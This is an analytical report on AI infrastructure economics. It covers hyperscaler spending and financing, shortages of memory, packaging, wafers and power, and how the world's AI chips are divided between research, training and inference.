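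### Where the money comes from

Until recently these companies paid for capex out of operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate before any investment. What remains after capex is free cash flow. Epoch AI fitted trends to the filings of the five hyperscalers from mid-2023 to early 2026 and found capex growing by about 70 per cent a year and operating cash flow by 23 per cent. At these rates, the ratio of capex to operating cash flow is multiplied by 1.7 ÷ 1.23, or 1.38, each year. A company that now spends 70 per cent of its operating cash flow on capex would be spending all of it in about 13 months.

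On these trends, the five companies' combined capex would overtake their operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Alphabet was projected to reach that point in early 2027 and Meta in the third quarter of 2027, but both already had negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, as did Amazon. Amazon's free cash flow over the past year was minus $42.4 billion, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). Microsoft still expects its free cash flow to stay positive through its 2027 fiscal year.

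Alphabet's shortfall is partly temporary. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, calculates that the company's capex was 121 per cent of its operating cash flow. But tax payments, unpaid customer bills, growing inventory and similar items absorbed $17.4 billion of cash in the quarter. Without them, operating cash flow would have covered the capex.

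Alphabet also made a profit of $26.2 billion in the same quarter. This is possible because accountants spread the cost of an asset over its life. A server that costs $60,000 and lasts six years uses $60,000 of cash at once, but reduces profit by only $10,000 a year. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on new assets that quarter and recorded $8.4 billion of depreciation, so it has yet to deduct much of the cost from its profits.

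Borrowing and share sales fill the gap. By June 2026 the five hyperscalers had raised $255 billion, more than twice as much as in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026). Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of shares in the third quarter. The companies are also using more large leases, according to FactSet (2026). A lease commits them to years of payments but requires little cash at signing, so it barely appears in cash capex.

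Suppliers also invest in their own customers, so some of the money comes back to them. Microsoft owns a stake in the AI developer Anthropic and recorded a $3.2 billion gain on it in the quarter to June 2026. Herrera (2026) reports in *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* that Anthropic, in turn, has committed to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computing capacity by May 2033, whether or not it uses that capacity.

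A simplified case shows why this worries people. A cloud company invests $10 billion in a start-up, which spends all of it on computing that costs the cloud company $6 billion to provide. The cloud company reports $10 billion of revenue and $4 billion of profit, and investors may value both firms more highly. Yet no outside customer has paid anything, and the cloud company has $6 billion less cash and only a stake in the start-up in return. If the start-up fails, the cloud company loses both a customer and its investment.

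Microsoft's exposure to Anthropic is modest by this standard. The commitment averages about $7 billion a year, and nearly 90 per cent of Microsoft's cloud revenue in its last fiscal year came from customers other than frontier AI developers. Microsoft's contracted future revenue depends more on these developers. It grew by 84 per cent in a year, but by only 25 per cent excluding OpenAI.

### Whether revenue justifies the spending

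Sceptics point out that sales are far smaller than investment. Dubach puts direct AI revenue at about 15 per cent of AI capex and cites David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia, who calculated that the industry needs $600 billion of revenue a year to justify its infrastructure. Dubach estimates actual annual revenue at $50 billion to $100 billion. That range now looks out of date, because Anthropic's annualised revenue alone rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly close to $45 billion by May.

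Comparing one year's revenue with one year's capex is also too harsh, because the assets last for years. With Alphabet's split, $100 billion of capex buys $65 billion of servers, which last six years, and $35 billion of data centres, which are assumed to last 20. Spread over those lifetimes, the cost is about $12.6 billion a year (65 ÷ 6 + 35 ÷ 20). If capex has been growing by 70 per cent a year, adding the cost of earlier purchases brings the annual total to about 29 per cent of the latest year's capex, before electricity, staff or interest. Revenue equal to 15 per cent of capex would not cover that, so the case for the spending depends on revenue growing quickly.

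In the third quarter of 2026, revenue grew by 48 per cent at Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, and more than doubled at Google Cloud. Amazon believes its cloud division can grow by more than 40 per cent in both 2027 and 2028. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said that demand still exceeds supply. But shares in Alphabet, Google's parent, fell almost 13 per cent after search growth slowed and earnings missed forecasts. Slower growth in older businesses matters because their cash has paid for most of the buildout.

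An August 2026 analysis by Epoch AI, which used Anthropic as a case study, concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to frontier developers getting more computing capacity. That seems right for the next year or so, given how much the hyperscalers have raised. The conclusion is less certain for 2028, because lenders can change their minds much faster than a company can get out of a six-year purchase commitment.

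### If spending stops growing

The stock would keep growing even if spending stopped growing. The table starts from 50 million H100e at the end of 2026, including 30 million added during that year. These are round numbers close to the extrapolated world total, and the table does not subtract retired chips.

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flat spending, chips improve 30% a year** | | | | |
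| Capacity added (million H100e) | 30 | 39 | 51 | 66 |
| Closing stock (million H100e) | 50 | 89 | 140 | 206 |
| Growth in the stock | 2.5 times | 1.8 times | 1.6 times | 1.5 times |
| **Flat spending, no improvement in chips** | | | | |
| Capacity added (million H100e) | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Closing stock (million H100e) | 50 | 80 | 110 | 140 |
| Growth in the stock | 2.5 times | 1.6 times | 1.4 times | 1.3 times |
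| **Spending grows 70% a year, chips improve 30%** | | | | |
| Capacity added (million H100e) | 30 | 66 | 147 | 324 |
| Closing stock (million H100e) | 50 | 116 | 263 | 587 |
| Growth in the stock | 2.5 times | 2.3 times | 2.3 times | 2.2 times |

With flat spending and improving chips, the stock quadruples in three years, but its growth rate falls each year towards 30 per cent, the rate at which chips improve. If chips also stopped improving, growth would fall towards zero, and the stock would level off once retirements matched purchases. Retirements would make little difference before 2030, because buyers had acquired only about 1.6 million H100e by the end of 2023.

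The stock would keep growing even if companies cut their spending sharply. If they halved it in 2027 and chips still improved by 30 per cent, they would add 19.5 million H100e, and the stock would grow by 39 per cent that year.

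## Shortages of memory, packaging and power

Spending adds to the stock of AI chips only as fast as factories can make the parts. Memory is probably the scarcest part in late 2026, followed closely by processor wafers. Advanced packaging limited production in late 2024 and early 2025, but its supply has largely caught up. Electricity is a separate limit because it affects how many chips can run, not how many chips factories can make.

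### From wafer to running chip

Production starts with a wafer, a disc of silicon 30 centimetres across. TSMC prints processors on it and cuts it into dozens of dies, each holding one processor or part of one. The main American AI chips use TSMC's 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre processes, names that refer to manufacturing generations, not actual measurements. TSMC has about 90 per cent of the world's capacity to make chips this advanced.

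HBM consists of stacked dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all HBM. TSMC then mounts the processor dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with wiring dense enough to carry data between them. This step is called advanced packaging, and TSMC's main process for it is CoWoS. A failed package wastes the dies and memory already attached to it.

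Server makers put the finished chips on boards with CPUs, ordinary memory, networking and cooling. Simpler parts can run short at this stage. In November 2026 NVIDIA (2026) announced agreements with Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics for more substrates, the small boards beneath the chip packages. The last step is to install the servers in a data centre with enough power.

Epoch AI assumes that TSMC finishes a chip's dies about ten weeks before the chip is sold and starts packaging about eight weeks before. A shortage of parts therefore affects chip sales roughly a quarter later.

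### The scarcest input sets output

A chip needs all of these inputs in fairly fixed amounts, and a surplus of one cannot make up for a lack of another. Output therefore follows a minimum:

chips in operation = the smallest value of (supply of an input ÷ amount needed per chip)

The quantities in this example are invented.

| Input | Supply in a quarter | Needed per chip | Chips this allows |
|---|---|---|---|
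| Processor wafers | 120,000 | 1/25 of a wafer | 3.0 million |
| HBM | 480 million gigabytes | 200 gigabytes | 2.4 million |
| Packaging wafers | 170,000 | 1/16 of a wafer | 2.7 million |
| Servers | 350,000 | 1/8 of a server | 2.8 million |
| New data-centre power | 5.2 gigawatts | 2 kilowatts | 2.6 million |

HBM limits the total to 2.4 million chips. If memory makers deliver 10 per cent more, the total rises by only 8 per cent, to 2.6 million, because there isn't enough power to run more chips. Any chips made with the remaining HBM are stored unused in a warehouse.

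The number of chips the memory can supply also depends on chip design. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM. If every chip in the example carried that much, 480 million gigabytes would be enough for only 1.67 million chips, although each could do more work.

Real production is less rigid than the formula because companies keep reserves. Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026, including $3.8 billion of raw materials, and Epoch AI thinks much of the raw materials was HBM. A company can draw on such reserves for a few months, so the formula is more accurate over a year than over a single quarter.

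### How Epoch AI identified the bottlenecks of 2025

Epoch AI estimated what share of the world's supply of each component went to the four largest US chip designers, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. It started with its estimates of chips sold, then added chips still in inventory and chips left unsold because of export rules. It multiplied the total by the amount of each component in a chip, allowed for defects, and divided the result by world supply.

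TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so the estimate relies on analysts, who put capacity at 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 a month at the end of 2025. If capacity rose steadily between the midpoints of those ranges, it totalled about 645,000 wafers for 2025. Nvidia used around 377,000 of them, or 58 per cent, and the four designers together used 87 per cent.

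Epoch AI measures HBM in dollars:

HBM needed = chips × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield

A million B300s would need $3.8 billion of HBM, assuming a price of $12 a gigabyte and a packaging yield (the share of packages that work) of 90 per cent. On the same assumptions, a million H100s, with 80 gigabytes each, would need $1.1 billion. The move from H100s to B300s therefore raised demand for memory much faster than the number of chips grew. The world HBM market was worth about $35 billion in 2025.

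| Share of world supply used by the four designers | October–December 2024 | January–March 2025 | October–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced packaging | 98% | 99% | 84% |
| HBM | 64% | 85% | 97% |

Over the whole of 2025 they used about 90 per cent of the HBM but only 10 per cent of the advanced processor wafers. Another version of Epoch AI's analysis gives over 90 per cent for both HBM and packaging and 12 per cent for wafers. In both versions, packaging and HBM limited production, and processor dies did not.

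AI chip designers would have a high share of HBM and CoWoS even in a glut, because hardly anyone else uses them, so a high share does not by itself prove a shortage. Better evidence of one is that SK Hynix and Micron had sold all their HBM for the year and that TSMC's chief executive repeatedly described CoWoS as sold out. AI chip designers' low share of wafers is more informative, because it meant that they could get more wafers by outbidding phone and PC makers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) calls wafers a "softer constraint" for this reason.

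Epoch AI's quarterly estimates are less certain than its annual ones. The 97 per cent figure depends partly on its assumptions that about 70 per cent of the unfinished chips Nvidia held in late January 2026 had reached packaging, and that all the HBM for those chips had been used by the end of December. Some of that HBM was probably used in January, so the figure may be a little too high. The annual estimates agree well with those of outside analysts. For example, Epoch AI puts Nvidia's share of the HBM market at 69 per cent, and the research firm TrendForce puts it at 68 per cent.

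### Which input is scarcest in late 2026

Packaging is no longer the most likely main bottleneck for AI chips. TrendForce expects TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity to reach 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, and the gap between demand and supply to shrink from about 20 per cent early in the year to 10 per cent, according to TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*. Waiting times for AI chips have not fallen to match, which TechSoda attributes to a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The packaging shortage could ease more slowly than TrendForce expects, because Epoch AI's sources put capacity at the end of 2026 at only 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month.

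The case that processor wafers are the main bottleneck for AI is stronger than it was in 2025. In January, TSMC's management said its own wafer supply was the main bottleneck, ahead of electricity, according to Statementdog's transcript and summary of the earnings call, *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. In October, its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the gap between supply and demand was still large. He could not tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their orders while TSMC expanded (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*).

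Part of the reason is that newer chips, including Nvidia's Rubin, use the 3-nanometre process. SemiAnalysis estimates that AI takes just under 60 per cent of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers in 2026 and will take 86 per cent in 2027, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*. These shares are not comparable with Epoch AI's 10 per cent, which also covers the 5-nanometre process and counts only the AI chips of four designers.

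AI companies can gain wafers by outbidding phone makers only until phone makers have none left. Raising AI's share of wafers from 60 to 86 per cent gives it 43 per cent more from the same factories, but going from 86 to 100 per cent would add only 16 per cent. SemiAnalysis calculates that a quarter of the 3-nanometre wafers now going into smartphones would make 1.5 million more TPU v7s. Those chips would provide about 3.4 million H100e, or roughly a ninth of the capacity that chipmakers probably added worldwide in 2026.

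Further growth depends on new factories. 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, gives TSMC's schedule for 3-nanometre production: a plant in Tainan, Taiwan, in the first half of 2027, one in Arizona in the third quarter of that year, a second in Tainan in the first half of 2028, and one in Japan at some point in 2028. TSMC is also converting 5-nanometre equipment to 3-nanometre production.

Memory still looks scarcer than wafers. DRAM prices have risen more than fivefold, and some buyers cannot get the quantities in their contracts. But TSMC plans capacity with its customers years ahead, so a wafer shortage may affect prices less. By late 2027, when AI will have absorbed most of the 3-nanometre supply, wafers could well be scarcer than memory.

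The founder of SemiAnalysis compares these changes to "whack-a-mole", according to Wallstreetcn (2026). He expects the limit after 2028 to be extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. The Dutch company ASML makes fewer than 100 of them a year, and makers of both processors and memory need them.

### Why memory ran short

HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as ordinary DRAM for the same amount of memory, because its dies are larger and some fail in the added steps of stacking and testing. SemiAnalysis thinks the ratio could rise to nearly four.

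Suppose a memory maker has 100 wafers, each of which yields one unit of ordinary DRAM, while a unit of HBM takes three wafers. If it moves 20 wafers to HBM, it produces 80 units of DRAM and 6.7 of HBM. Its total output falls by 13 per cent, although it processes as many wafers as before. This is how demand for AI chips creates a shortage of memory for phones and laptops.

AI servers also use a lot of ordinary DRAM. Upcurious' *Which AI Bottleneck Matters Most Right Now?* estimates that a gigawatt of Rubin systems takes 170,000 DRAM wafers and 55,000 wafers of 3-nanometre processors. At those ratios, 660,000 processor wafers would be enough for 12 gigawatts, but a supply of 1.7 million DRAM wafers would limit the total to 10.

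Memory makers were badly placed to respond because they had stopped building new plants in 2023, when they were losing money. Upcurious estimates that a new plant takes two to three years, while the research firm TechInsights puts it at more than three, as reported in 박 (2026), *AI가 바꾼 공식…"메모리 공급난, 몇 분기로 안 끝난다*. Micron expects the first wafers from its Idaho plant in mid-2027. According to *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, SK Hynix's new plants will bring little relief before late 2027. Some of the delay is by choice, because the makers put profit ahead of volume, which IDC (2026) calls "deliberate supply discipline".

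Herbst (2026) reports in *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* that the contract price of a common 16-gigabit DRAM chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 eleven months later. The chip holds 2 gigabytes, so the price per gigabyte rose from $4.35 to $24. If HBM needs three times as much wafer per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM, memory makers would have to charge about $72 a gigabyte for it to earn the same revenue per wafer. In late 2024 an older type of HBM sold for $12 to $15 a gigabyte. Unless HBM prices have also multiplied, memory makers now have a reason to move wafers back to ordinary DRAM, and AI chip designers have to pay enough for HBM to keep them from doing so.

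Memory was already the largest part of the cost of making an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that its share of component costs rose from 52 per cent in early 2024 to 63 per cent in late 2025. At 63 per cent, Nvidia's B200, which costs about $6,400 to make, contains roughly $4,000 of HBM. If the price of HBM doubled and Nvidia passed on only the extra cost, the chip's $37,200 price would rise by 11 per cent. Google's TPU v7 contains perhaps $3,100 of HBM and costs Google about $12,000, so the same doubling would raise that cost by 26 per cent. Expensive memory therefore reduces the advantage of designing chips in-house.

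Higher component prices are already adding large sums to capex without adding capacity. They account for about $25 billion, or 13 per cent, of Microsoft's $190 billion outlook for a fiscal year, and led Meta to raise its 2026 range by $10 billion, according to *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* (2026).

### Scarcity until 2030 or a glut by 2028

The longest forecasts of scarcity come largely from companies that sell memory. SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, said in July that 2027 would be the worst year and that the shortage would last until 2030 (Roach, 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*). He said this on the day SK Hynix's shares began trading on Nasdaq. Gerry Chen, who runs the Taiwanese memory company Team Group, expects the worst to last until mid-2027 and does not expect supply to match demand before the second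 half of 2028. His company's gross margin rose to 49 per cent in the third quarter. Customers who believe such forecasts are more likely to sign long contracts at today's prices.

Some forecasters that don't sell memory agree, however. The research firm Gartner expected DRAM supply to stay tight until 2030, with no real rebalancing before 2028, in Masters (2026), *AI Has Rewritten the Semiconductor Memory Cycle*. TechInsights also expects a long shortage, and IDC thinks the imbalance will last beyond 2027 in important parts of the market.

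Others think 2028 will be the turning point. *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 27* (Hwang, 2026), from the research firm Counterpoint, forecasts that a wave of new production will start changing the market that year. *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) describes investors' growing worry about oversupply and notes that SK Hynix's Yongin plants could add output from 2028. *Samsung's $34 Billion HBM Bet Raises Memory Glut Risks* (Castellano, 2026) also places the risk of oversupply at the time the new factories open. Willy Shih of Harvard Business School expects volume production from new plants in late 2027 or 2028 and points out that memory booms have always ended when new supply arrived.

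Almost nobody in either camp expects enough new supply in 2027, because any plant that could open by then is already under construction. Whether the shortage lasts into 2028 depends on how fast demand grows. Suppose that demand is 100 units in 2026 and supply is 85, and that supply grows by 15 per cent in 2027, to 98, and by 30 per cent in 2028, to 127. If demand grows by 30 per cent a year, it reaches 130 and then 169, and the shortage gets worse. If demand grows by only 10 per cent a year, it reaches 110 and then 121, so buyers are still short in 2027 but supply exceeds demand by 5 per cent in 2028.

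Forecasts of scarcity through 2027 are therefore based on construction schedules, while those for 2030 depend mainly on guesses about AI spending. Hoarding makes those guesses harder. *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, describes reports of hoarding by both street traders and large manufacturers. A company that needs 100 units and expects to receive only 70 per cent of its order may ask for 143. When supplies improve, it cancels the excess, and suppliers learn that some of the demand they were building for did not exist.

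### Electricity and sites

AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI. Since mid-2024 the power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months (2.3-fold growth a year) and its computing capacity every seven (3.3-fold). Computing capacity per watt at these record-setting sites has therefore grown about 1.4-fold a year. If the whole market improved at that pace, capacity additions growing 2.5-fold a year would need only about 1.75 times as much new power each year. A few record-setting sites are weak evidence for the whole market, but newer chips clearly ease the power problem.

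Delivering electricity to a data centre is harder than generating it. A developer applies to a utility, which checks whether its lines, substations and power stations can handle the extra load. Applicants wait in a queue because each large connection changes how much power is available for the next one, and applications for sites that are never built make the queue longer. A site that needs new transmission lines may wait years for a connection, although developers can build the largest data centres in under two years. A finished 1-gigawatt site without a connection would leave about 700,000 H100s idle.

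Some operators therefore generate power on site, "behind the meter", meaning on their own side of the grid connection. The options include gas turbines, modified aircraft engines, fuel cells and large piston engines. TBPN Digest's *Chips or energy what actually bottlenecks the AI buildout in 2026* (2026) notes that the engine maker Cummins builds about a million diesel engines a year and could adapt some of them to generate power.

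On-site power usually costs more than grid power, but AI companies can afford it. Suppose a $37,200 chip and its share of the cooling and other equipment draw 2 kilowatts, or about 17,500 kilowatt-hours a year. Raising the price of electricity from 10 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour adds $1,750 a year. If the chip has a useful life of six years, leaving it idle wastes about $6,200 a year before counting lost revenue, so the operator should pay the higher price for power.

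Local opposition is harder to overcome with money. Residents object to noise, water use and the effect on their electricity bills, and also to air pollution where a site generates its own power from gas. A local authority can refuse a permit even where the grid has spare capacity. Developers can often move to another site, but they lose time and have to join another queue for a grid connection.

Observers disagree about whether power already limits the world's total AI computing capacity. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thought in early 2026 that chips were the constraint and that energy would probably replace them by 2027, according to TBPN Digest. The founder of SemiAnalysis doubts that power will be the final limit because there are so many ways to generate it. TSMC sent its own staff to check construction and power supplies at US data centres, and Wei said in October that its customers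 were well prepared, according to 张. TSMC benefits from optimism about AI, but it would also suffer if it built factories for chips that customers had no power to run, so its assessment deserves some trust. Microsoft did cut its capex forecast that month because data-centre capacity was delivered late. Power and construction are clearly delaying particular sites, but there is little sign that they limit global growth as much as memory does.

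### How scarcity reaches buyers

Rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026. This is a strong sign of scarcity because rents normally fall as chips age and better ones arrive. It is also an early sign, since rents can change within days while a new chip takes months to make.

A rise in rental prices immediately affects a company without its own chips. If the rent of an H100 goes from $2.00 to $2.60 an hour, 10,000 of them for 90 days cost $56 million instead of $43 million. On a fixed budget of $43 million, the company can rent only about 7,700. The other 2,300 go to someone willing to pay more, so in the short run a higher price redistributes the stock of chips without increasing it.

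A 30 per cent rise in rents applies to newly rented chips. Large customers often have contracts lasting years, and companies that own their chips pay no rent. The remaining buyers compete for whatever capacity is free, and the price can move a lot when there is only a little of it.

Long-term contracts secure supply for some buyers and leave less for the rest. SK Hynix's long-term agreements cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. *The AI Shortage That Could Become a Glut* reports that Micron has sold 75 per cent of its 2027 supply, but the article's publisher, The Culled Criterion, is an AI-assisted news site, and the figure needs better confirmation. Some customers have offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and the lithography machines inside them.

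Nvidia has made the largest commitments to suppliers. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that they had reached $390 billion by November 2026, more than three times the company's revenue for the quarter. Few competitors could promise suppliers nearly as much, but Nvidia risks owing the money even if demand for its chips falls.

Chen says that Team Group's suppliers deliver less than they contracted to, so the company has to buy the rest on the spot market at 30 to 50 per cent above the contract price. When suppliers cannot fill every order, they choose which customers go short, and a small customer has less to offer them than Nvidia does.

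In 2025, Nvidia's purchases of HBM rose from about $8.4 billion to $24.3 billion, and its share of the market rose from 46 to 69 per cent. Epoch AI's market-share figures imply that AMD, Google and Amazon together roughly doubled their purchases, from about $3.5 billion to a little over $7 billion. Purchases by all other buyers fell from about $6 billion to $3.5 billion. Much of that decline was in China, where US export controls had cut off most HBM sales from the end of 2024.

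## How installed chips are used and when they are retired

At the end of 2025, about 16 million H100e of AI chips were running worldwide, assuming chips took three months to go from sale to operation. The five best-supplied AI developers used roughly 6 million H100e, about half to develop models and half to serve users. The other 10 million went to smaller developers, cloud customers and other kinds of AI, such as the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media. Owners have retired few chips so far.

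### Who uses the chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity each of the five developers uses for research, training and inference, no matter who owns the chips. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX.

| Developer | In use, December 2025 (million H100e) | 90 per cent range | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
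| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |
| Total | 6.1 | | 38% |

OpenAI has disclosed that its data centres had a power capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. An H100 and its share of the server and network draw about 1.45 kilowatts, so 1.9 gigawatts could run 1.3 million of them. A Blackwell chip in a GB200 system draws 2.09 kilowatts but counts as 2.5 H100s, so the same power could run enough Blackwells to equal 2.3 million H100s. OpenAI has both kinds, and Epoch AI uses Nvidia's sales mix to estimate a total of 1.74 million H100 equivalents. A separate calculation from OpenAI's $16.3 billion cloud bill for 2025 gives 1.64 million.

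The power figure for Anthropic, 1.4 gigawatts, comes from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors. It would mean that Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power capacity, yet its cloud bill was only 42 per cent as large. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, and it relies heavily on Amazon's cheap Trainium2 chips, which could explain the gap. Epoch AI estimates that a single Amazon campus in Indiana was running Trainium2 chips equivalent to about 470,000 H100s, which makes a total above a million H100 equivalents plausible.

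Google DeepMind's computing capacity is hard to estimate because it shares Google's fleet with other users. Google owned about 5 million H100e, of which perhaps 3.4 million were running. Its finance chief said that about half of its machine-learning capacity served Google Cloud. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models and research used 35 per cent of the cloud half and 57 per cent of the other half, or 46 per cent overall. It similarly guesses that about half of Meta's running chips went to Meta's frontier laboratory. Either guess could be wrong by hundreds of thousands of H100e.

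In May, Epoch AI judged that the five developers together probably used less than half of the world's running capacity. The September estimates support this if chips take three months to install. If they take six, only about 12 million H100e were running, and the developers' 6.1 million would be 51 per cent of that. But a longer delay would also lower the 6.1 million, because the estimates for DeepMind and Meta leave out chips waiting for installation. Less than half is therefore still the best estimate.

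### Research, final training runs and inference

In 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development and $1.8 billion on inference, according to Epoch AI. In 2025 it divided a much larger budget roughly evenly between the two. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025.

Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, uses the filing to give a more recent split of Anthropic's computing costs. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and the company estimated that less than a third of this went on serving customers. Inference had taken 40 per cent in 2025. The two sources may define inference differently, but there is no sign in either that serving customers is crowding out Anthropic's research, even though its revenue reached $11.6 billion in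 the second quarter.

Only a small part of R&D computing goes to the final training run, which produces the released model. Before that run, developers train small models to test ideas, generate artificial training data and start some runs that they later abandon. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared three companies, including MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their computing costs when they went public.

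| | R&D computing ($ million) | Period | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5,000 | 2024 | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | 216 | July 2024 to June 2025 | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | 141 | October 2024 to September 2025 | 22.6% |

A company that follows others should need fewer experiments, because it can learn from published work and train on the leaders' outputs. MiniMax fits this idea but Z.ai does not, and MiniMax's share depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for one video model. Three companies are too few to settle the question, but at all three, experiments and other preparation cost several times as much as the final runs.

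A single large model can account for most of a developer's yearly spending on final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At $2 per chip-hour, using 65,000 chips for 120 days would have cost about $375 million, most of the roughly $500 million OpenAI spent on final runs in 2024.

The table shows roughly how the running stock was divided at the end of 2025, if OpenAI's even split between R&D and inference held for all five developers and final runs took 12 per cent of R&D capacity.

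| Use | Million H100e | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Research and experiments at the five developers | 2.7 | 17% |
| Final training runs at the five developers | 0.4 | 2% |
| Inference at the five developers | 3.1 | 19% |
| Recommender systems and other internal work at Google and Meta | 1.6 | 10% |
| Everything else | 8.3 | 52% |

Recommender systems predict which post, video or advertisement a person will respond to. Meta's are large neural networks of the same general type as language models, and they make trillions of recommendations a day. Commentators made an offhand estimate in mid-2025 that these systems used 50 to 60 per cent of Meta's GPUs. Meta did say early that year that most of its 2025 capex would go to its core business rather than generative AI. Meta earns more than $200 billion a year from advertising, so even a small improvement in recommendations can pay for many chips.

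The last row is larger than all the others combined, and nobody has a good breakdown of it. It includes chips used by less well-funded developers, by companies that run freely downloadable models, and for AI in images, biology and robotics. It also includes the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, perhaps up to 0.4 million H100e.

### How much arithmetic a training run gets

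The size of a training run depends on four quantities:

training FLOP = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

For 100,000 H100s running for 90 days at 30 per cent utilisation, this gives:

100,000 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.30 × 7,776,000 ≈ 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP

The run takes 216 million chip-hours and costs about $430 million at $2 per chip-hour. Doubling utilisation to 60 per cent would halve the time and cost, so developers put a lot of engineering into raising it.

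Peak performance and utilisation must refer to the same numerical precision. An H100's 16-bit peak is half its 8-bit peak, so a 16-bit run at 40 per cent utilisation uses only 20 per cent of the chip's capacity as measured in H100e, which is based on the 8-bit peak. Such a run would perform about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days on the same 100,000 chips.

### Why utilisation is far below 100 per cent

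During training, each chip repeatedly processes some data, exchanges results with other chips and updates its parameters. In an invented example, one such step takes 10 seconds. The arithmetic would take 4 seconds at peak speed. The chip spends another 2.5 seconds waiting for its own memory, 2.5 waiting for results from other chips and 1 waiting for the slowest chip to finish. Utilisation is therefore 40 per cent. If breakdowns and restarts take up a tenth of the day, utilisation over the whole day falls to 36 per cent.

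Using more chips for one job usually leaves each chip idle for a larger share of the time, because each has less arithmetic to do between exchanges of data and a single fault can stop the whole job. Engineers try to overlap communication with calculation, for example by sending one layer's results while the chip calculates the next.

Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent for the main phase of training. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 38 to 43 per cent for a large 16-bit run on H100s. Denain and Wu chose a lower range partly because the Chinese companies' H800 chips have the H100's peak speed but slower connections.

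Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes, uses a smaller share of chips' computing capacity. The model generates its attempts piece by piece (inference), and chips spend much of that time reading memory. Denain and Wu put utilisation at 5 to 20 per cent in their main text but 1 to 10 per cent in their appendix, so the cost of this phase is especially uncertain.

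Experiments also waste more of the hardware than final runs do, because researchers' jobs crash, need debugging or leave gaps between them. Final runs therefore account for a larger share of the arithmetic than of the spending. If they take 12 per cent of R&D chip-hours at 30 per cent utilisation, and everything else runs at 15 per cent, they perform 21 per cent of the arithmetic.

Cloud companies often use "utilisation" to mean the share of hours in which a chip has any work. A chip can be busy all day and still deliver 30 per cent of its peak performance. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, describes software that Anthropic has built to keep its Trainium, TPU, Nvidia and AMD chips busy by sending each job to a suitable type. This can increase busy hours without changing how fast a chip works during them.

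### The largest sites

Training is easiest when all the chips are in one place, because they exchange a lot of data. According to Epoch AI, the largest AI data centre in August 2024 was Google's site at Papillion, Nebraska, with 80,000 H100e, and the record has doubled about every seven months since. SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 reached 200,000 in February 2025, and an Amazon site built for Anthropic reached 470,000 that December. Meta's Prometheus site had 760,000 by late May 2026. Epoch AI projects that the largest site will exceed 1 million in the second half of 2026 and reach 2 million in late 2027.

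At 30 per cent utilisation, 760,000 H100e could perform about 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. But few sites devote all their chips to one run. Colossus 2, for example, serves SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor.

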